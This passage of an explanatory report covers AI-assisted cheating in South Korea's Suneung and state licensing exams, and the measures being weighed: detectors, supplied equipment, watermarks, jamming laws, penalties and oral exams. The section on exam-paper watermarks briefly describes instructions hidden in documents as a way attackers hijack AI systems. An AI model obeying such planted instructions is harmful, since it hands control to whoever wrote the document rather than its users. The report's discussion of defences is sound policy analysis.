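The government's response probably began before the resignation. *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026) reports that Lee called for a swift overhaul of the national testing system on Friday, 20 November. That day, Prime Minister Han Seong-sook launched a government-wide task force on Suneung cheating. When Lee accepted the resignation on Sunday, he told the prime minister to take responsibility for the follow-up to the exam, so the work did not have to wait for a new education minister.

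### Has Lee named a successor?

Lee does not appear to have named a new education minister by 5 December. On the day of the resignation, the president's spokesperson said only that the appointment would follow the usual procedures.

The next day, Lee announced a cabinet reshuffle that included nominees for foreign minister and unification minister and a new head of the spy agency (Bahk, 2026, *Ex-Justice Minister Kang tapped as spy agency chief*). The education post stayed vacant, but one day was very little time to find and vet a candidate, so the vacancy is weak evidence of Lee's plans.

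Lee also had reason to choose the next minister carefully. His first choice for the post in 2025, a university professor, had been accused of plagiarism, and his second was Choi, a former head of a regional education office. On 24 November, 뉴스핌 reported speculation that he might pick a politician this time, though it said an education specialist was still possible.

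## Can in-person exams be made secure against AI?

In-person exams probably can't be made completely secure against AI, though exam bodies can make cheating much harder. The most promising ideas are to keep candidates' belongings out of the room and, in smaller exams, to ask successful candidates to explain their answers. Looking for radio signals seems less promising, because an AI that runs on a cheat's phone doesn't need to send any. Nobody has published a test of any of these proposals against people trying to beat them.

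### What the government is reviewing

The president's office set up a task force on 16 November and planned to keep it going after the Suneung to discuss an overhaul of state exams, according to 문 (2026), in *靑, 'AI 부정행위 비상 대응 TF' 구성…수능일까지 비상 근무*. On 24 November the prime minister said each ministry would investigate suspicious cases in its own past exams, 뉴스핌 reports. The next day Lim Kwang-hyun, the president's chief of staff, reviewed the response across 844 state exams. 아이뉴스24 reports that Lim told officials to consider:

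- keeping out everything except permitted items;
- adding watermarks or hidden instructions to exam papers so that AI won't answer them;
- storing exam records for five more years, possibly in digital form;
- in the longer term, changing how exams assess people and working with other countries.

By early December the government was also leaning towards dropping the disaster alerts, because critics thought an emergency warning system should not be used to police an exam. It planned a public contest for anti-cheating ideas and might try out some of the technology in the 2027 mock exams, according to 위키트리. An education ministry official said nothing had been decided.

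Storing records for longer is the easiest of these to justify. Investigators often learn about a method of cheating only after the exam, and they can't re-examine papers that officials have destroyed. The alerts exposed about half of the device cases at the Suneung, so dropping them leaves a gap in detection.

### Stricter screening

Screening has the most funding and political support. On 13 November, two days before Han confessed, the lawmaker Kim Wi-sang proposed 6.57 billion won for detectors and monitors in licensing exams, according to *Lawmaker seeks $4.9 mil. budget to detect AI smart glasses cheating* (Jung, 2026). Parliament later added more than three times as much to the labour ministry's budget.

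The main problem with detectors is choosing how sensitive they should be, and money doesn't solve it. A metal detector creates a changing magnetic field and picks up the currents this produces in metal. If staff set it to find a tiny camera, it also reacts to zips, buttons and ordinary glasses.

Radio detectors have the same problem, as 윤 (2026) explains in *통신 끄고 0.1초 만에 전송…전파·반도체 탐지기도 속수무책인 이유*. Models that cost 100,000 to 200,000 won ($75 to $150) mostly beep at any signal above a certain strength. On a sensitive setting they pick up the phones of people walking past the school, and on a less sensitive one they can miss the device in the room. Better models let staff control the area the detector covers, but cost tens of millions of won each.

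At 28 people to a room, the Suneung needs about 19,700 rooms. Putting a 20-million-won detector in each would cost roughly 394 billion won, or $300 million. One per test site would cost only about 26 billion won, but staff would have to carry it around, and a cheat could receive data in the restroom while the detector was elsewhere. Even if good detectors gave false alarms in only 1 percent of rooms during each paper, staff would have to investigate nearly 200 rooms every time.

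Screening for devices has had discouraging results so far. Hanyang University used metal and radio detectors at its essay test on 29 November, but a miniature camera still got in. In the July LEET, a candidate wearing smart glasses passed an inspection of everyone's glasses, and supervisors noticed the pair only during the exam.

A cheaper approach is to supply equipment instead of inspecting it. The Suneung already did this with pens and correction tape. HRDK could do the same with calculators, a step that would have removed the trigger from Han's system. Even buying a 10,000-won calculator for each of the 16,856 people who took the first-stage tax law paper would cost about 170 million won, compared with the 7.2 billion won HRDK has for radio detectors. Candidates would complain about losing a calculator they had practised on for years, but HRDK could announce the model well in advance.

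Supplied equipment doesn't stop someone from strapping a phone to their waist, though. Staff have to search people or detect the phone electronically, and electronic detection is getting harder.

### AI that runs on the device itself

Han said his method sent pictures out of the exam room. Many of the new checks try to block or detect the connection this requires. An AI model running on the cheat's own phone would not need that connection, because the pictures would never leave the room.

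| Check | AI outside the room | AI on a phone in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off public Wi-Fi | Forces the cheat to find another connection | No effect |
| Jamming mobile signals | Blocks mobile connections | No effect |
| Disaster alert | Rings most connected phones | Silent if the phone is offline |
| Radio detector | May find the connection | May find only a short-range link, or nothing if the camera is wired to the phone |
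| Records from carriers and AI companies | May show the questions being sent | No record of the questions |
| Metal detector or search | Can find the equipment | Can find the equipment |

Exam bodies have some protection for now because models small enough to run on a phone are still weak. 윤 reports that two Google models for mobile devices, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, scored about 207 and 247 out of 450 on the November Suneung, while the best online models got full marks. A student who could score 350 unaided would do worse by copying from either mobile model.

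That protection is unlikely to last. In 2025, a model small enough to run on a laptop already scored 95.7 on typed Suneung mathematics questions. A cheat can also hide a more powerful computer in a bag nearby and connect to it by Bluetooth. Storing bags further away would help prevent this and cost almost nothing.

Detectors can miss online cheating too. A device that stores its pictures and sends them in a tenth-of-a-second burst gives a patrolling inspector very little signal to detect. Some detectors respond to semiconductors instead of signals and can find electronics that are switched off, but they also react to permitted electronics such as hearing aids. They are more useful for checking one suspicious object than a room full of people.

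After the Suneung, officials began analysing Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that specialist supervisors had recorded at the test sites, 전자신문 reports. This might uncover devices that nobody noticed during the exam. But many phones regularly change the identifier they broadcast, so a recorded signal may not lead to a person. A phone that was offline with its Bluetooth off won't be in the recordings.

### Exam papers that AI refuses to read

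The government is considering two kinds of watermark. One would label the page as an exam paper and include a request that AI not answer it. The other would be a pattern, invisible to people, that interferes with how a model reads the image. Printing either one would probably be cheap compared with installing detectors in every room.

The first kind would need help from AI companies. They train models not to follow instructions hidden in documents, because attackers use them to hijack AI systems, so the companies would have to make an exception for exam papers. As a precedent, many photocopiers detect a pattern on banknotes and do not copy them. But a cheat could cover the mark, crop it out or use a model that ignores it.

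An invisible pattern would have to survive printing, poor lighting and a cheap camera, and it would have to confuse models that did not exist when KICE printed the paper. It must also be harmless to test-takers with poor eyesight. Testing it in a mock exam makes sense, but would give cheaters months to find a model that can read the page.

Song Gi-bong, a researcher at the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, went further at a parliamentary debate on 23 November and suggested encrypting the papers so that people could read them only through special glasses from the exam body, according to 아이뉴스24. These would replace people's own smart glasses, and a camera in a correction tape dispenser couldn't read the page. The exam body would need more than half a million pairs for the Suneung, and many of them would have to suit people who need prescription lenses. The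 glasses could also cause headaches during an eight-hour exam. The system might be worth testing in a small licensing exam first.

### Changing the law

Park Jeong-hun, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, announced two bills the day before the Suneung. One would amend the Radio Waves Act to allow jamming at test sites. The other would amend the Higher Education Act to make cooperation with AI companies compulsory, and Park wanted the government to ask them to block Suneung questions during the exam, 전자신문 reports.

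Article 29 of the Radio Waves Act generally bars radio interference, according to Nam (2026) in *Technical hurdles complicate efforts to curb AI cheating*. Parliament can change that, but a new law would not resolve the strongest objection to jamming, which is that the signal can spread beyond the school grounds and block a neighbour's emergency call.

Shielding a room with conductive material would be safer for the neighbours because it doesn't transmit anything. It seems impractical for 1,312 borrowed schools, but an exam body could build it into a permanent test centre.

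The bills described in the press do not seem to give proctors the power to search examinees, which is surprising because a search is one of the few checks that works equally well whether the AI runs online or on the phone itself. Parliament could allow a quick scan of everyone with a handheld detector, followed by a private check by someone of the same sex if it beeps. It would also have to decide what happens to anyone who refuses. The scans would mostly require staff time and an earlier start. The main objection is that hundreds of thousands of honest teenagers would be scanned to catch a few cheats, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it.

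There is more agreement about penalties. The ruling party supports the ten-year Suneung ban, and the People Power Party has proposed a special act with a ten-year ban from state exams. According to 아이뉴스24, the act would also make using electronic devices to cheat punishable by prison, with no option of a fine, and penalise people who supply the equipment or arrange the cheating.

Longer bans probably deter less than they seem to. If supervisors catch one cheat in a hundred, a ten-year ban averages out to 0.1 years per cheat, the same as a one-year ban if they catch one in ten. Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. Removing the option of a fine could backfire if prosecutors became reluctant to charge an anxious 18-year-old. The penalties for suppliers look more useful, since one seller can equip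 many cheats.

### Duties on device makers

ABC News reports that officials have discussed requiring smart devices to flash or make a sound while in use. 최 (2026), a former information security chief at the UN refugee agency, argues more broadly in *진화하는 AI 안경...시험부정 이렇게 막아야* that the law should make devices identify themselves instead of relying on people to spot them, because the devices get smaller and more ordinary-looking every year.

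Lights and sounds seem to help, since they reportedly gave away the smart glasses that HRDK's supervisors found in May and June. Similarly, since 2004 an industry standard has required phones sold in South Korea to play a loud shutter sound when they take a photo, even on silent, which would be hard to miss in an exam room.

However, people already avoid the shutter sound by using camera apps or phones from abroad. Meta's smart glasses have a light that comes on during recording, and in 2025 a hobbyist was disabling it for about $60. A duty on manufacturers would therefore be more effective against people who cheat with an unmodified product than against someone like Han, who modified his own equipment.

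Manufacturers and their customers would bear most of the cost. At the debate on 23 November, a trade ministry official said the government first had to define AI glasses, since some devices are ordinary electronics attached to a frame. The science ministry preferred safety guidelines to simple regulation because it expects the industry to grow. Neither ministry seemed eager to impose the duty that education officials had discussed a week earlier.

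Customs officials introduced a separate product code for AI glasses on 26 October, and they plan to require a formal import declaration for pairs bought from foreign websites. People could still import one pair for personal use without meeting the usual import requirements. These changes will give the government better import figures, but a customs official admitted that import checks could not prevent misuse. A rule that covers only glasses also misses bare camera parts.

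### Are written exams safer?

Written exams slow cheating down, but Han's case is strong evidence that they don't prevent it. He admits that he cheated in July's written exam, where he sat directly in front of a proctor and got the highest total score. The applicants caught with smart glasses at Yonsei University and the University of Seoul were also taking written tests, as was the person with the camera at Hanyang.

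The National Education Commission, which advises on long-term education policy, has proposed considering written-response and essay questions for the Suneung. It has also suggested absolute grading, in which grades depend on a fixed standard instead of other students' results. Educators told Jung that written formats wouldn't prevent AI cheating and could be hard to grade fairly.

Written questions have some security advantages. Candidates who cheat have to copy more, which gives proctors more chances to notice them, and their answers show some reasoning that investigators can ask them about. Neither advantage helped much in Han's case before he confessed.

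Marking would take a lot of work. Suppose 490,000 people each write four answers, and two markers each spend three minutes on every answer. That comes to 196,000 hours, or about 24 working days for a thousand markers. In 2026 the Suneung scores are due 22 calendar days after the exam.

Written questions may be worth having because they test things that multiple choice can't, but security is a poor reason to introduce them. Absolute grading would stop a cheat from lowering other people's grades, but the cheat could still take a university place from someone else.

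Some experts would rather turn the Suneung into a basic qualification and let universities choose students in their own way. That would reduce the incentive to cheat in the Suneung but increase it in universities' own tests, and Jung notes that it could also increase demand for private tutoring.

While this debate goes on, some state exams are adding multiple-choice questions, which worries candidates, 이데일리 reports.

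### Oral and practical exams

Of the 37 professional exams that HRDK runs, 15 include a face-to-face interview or practical test, according to Yonhap's *AI 커닝에 흔들린 국가자격시험…평가 방식도 바꿔야 하나* (2026). The tax accountant exam includes neither. Task forces under the prime minister and the labour ministry are considering more practical assessment for some licences and public-sector jobs. One official told 위키트리 that "the era of asking for multiple-choice knowledge is ending", and described a system in which companies or existing licence holders would assess people as they work.

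Weeks of practical work are very hard to fake with a hidden camera. But existing licence holders have a financial interest in keeping newcomers out, and candidates with family connections would find it easier to get a sympathetic assessor. South Koreans tolerate multiple-choice exams partly because the marker can't favour anyone.

A smaller change would be to interview people who have already passed the written stage about their own answers. Interviewing the 722 people on the 2026 tax exam list for 20 minutes each would take about 240 hours, or six days for five panels. An examiner could have asked Han how he reached a particular answer, then changed one of the numbers to see whether he could adapt it. Examiners would need to make allowances for nervous candidates, and should recheck a bad interview before failing anyone. Candidates could also use earphones in an interview, but checking one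 person's ears is easier than checking a whole room's.

The same interview would be impractical for the Suneung. It would take over 160,000 hours, or about 20 working days for a thousand panels.

### Computer-based exams and exams that allow AI

HRDK has funding for two more digital test centres. Moving an exam onto a computer doesn't stop anyone from photographing the screen, but a permanent centre can have lockers, cameras and trained staff, which a borrowed classroom lacks. The software can also give different questions to candidates sitting next to each other and record how long each answer took, so investigators could look for someone who spent the same 15 seconds on easy and hard questions.

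Test centres suit licensing exams better than the Suneung, because they can't seat half a million people on one day. KICE would have to spread the exam over many days and write several versions of equal difficulty, and students would argue about whose version was easier.

Exams could also allow AI. This would remove the incentive to hide it, and makes some sense for tax accountants, who can use AI at work. But it would make the current papers almost useless, since the best models already get full marks on the Suneung and on much of the first-stage tax exam. Examiners would have to keep finding tasks that a person using AI does better than AI alone, even as models improve. Candidates would also all need the same model, because richer ones could otherwise pay for a better one. None of the government's reported plans would allow AI in the Suneung.

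### What other countries have tried

China has the closest precedent for involving AI companies in exam security. In June 2025, several Chinese AI apps, including Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi, suspended photo recognition during the hours of the country's university entrance exam, for which over 13 million people had registered.

This weakens the South Korean government's argument that companies could not easily make a filter for one country. The Chinese companies switched off a whole feature, which is much simpler than recognising exam questions. But their apps mainly serve users in China, whereas South Korea would need American companies to cooperate, and those companies' customers use the feature for work. A cheat could also still use a foreign service or a model running on a phone.

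The SAT, a university admissions test widely used in the United States, does not allow test-takers to wear smart glasses. The rule is simple, but it depends on staff recognising the glasses. People whose only prescription glasses have a camera can bring another pair if they learn of the rule early enough. Norway has also restricted AI glasses, but rules about glasses would not have covered Han's camera.

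Other countries have cut internet access during exams, according to ZDNet Korea's *안경 벗기고 인터넷 끊고…AI 커닝에 달라진 세계 시험장* (2026). Iraq and Syria have done this for years, largely to stop people from leaking the questions. A shutdown is the most thorough way to block online AI, but also the most damaging, because businesses and hospitals lose their connections too.

There seems to be no good public evidence that any of these measures reduced AI cheating. Chinese exam sites also search people and jam signals, so a fall in cheating there would not show that switching off photo recognition had helped. The number of people caught with smart glasses is an unreliable measure of cheating abroad, as it is at HRDK. Here too, exam bodies could send in testers with hidden cameras, and compare the results in rooms that use a measure with those in rooms that don't.
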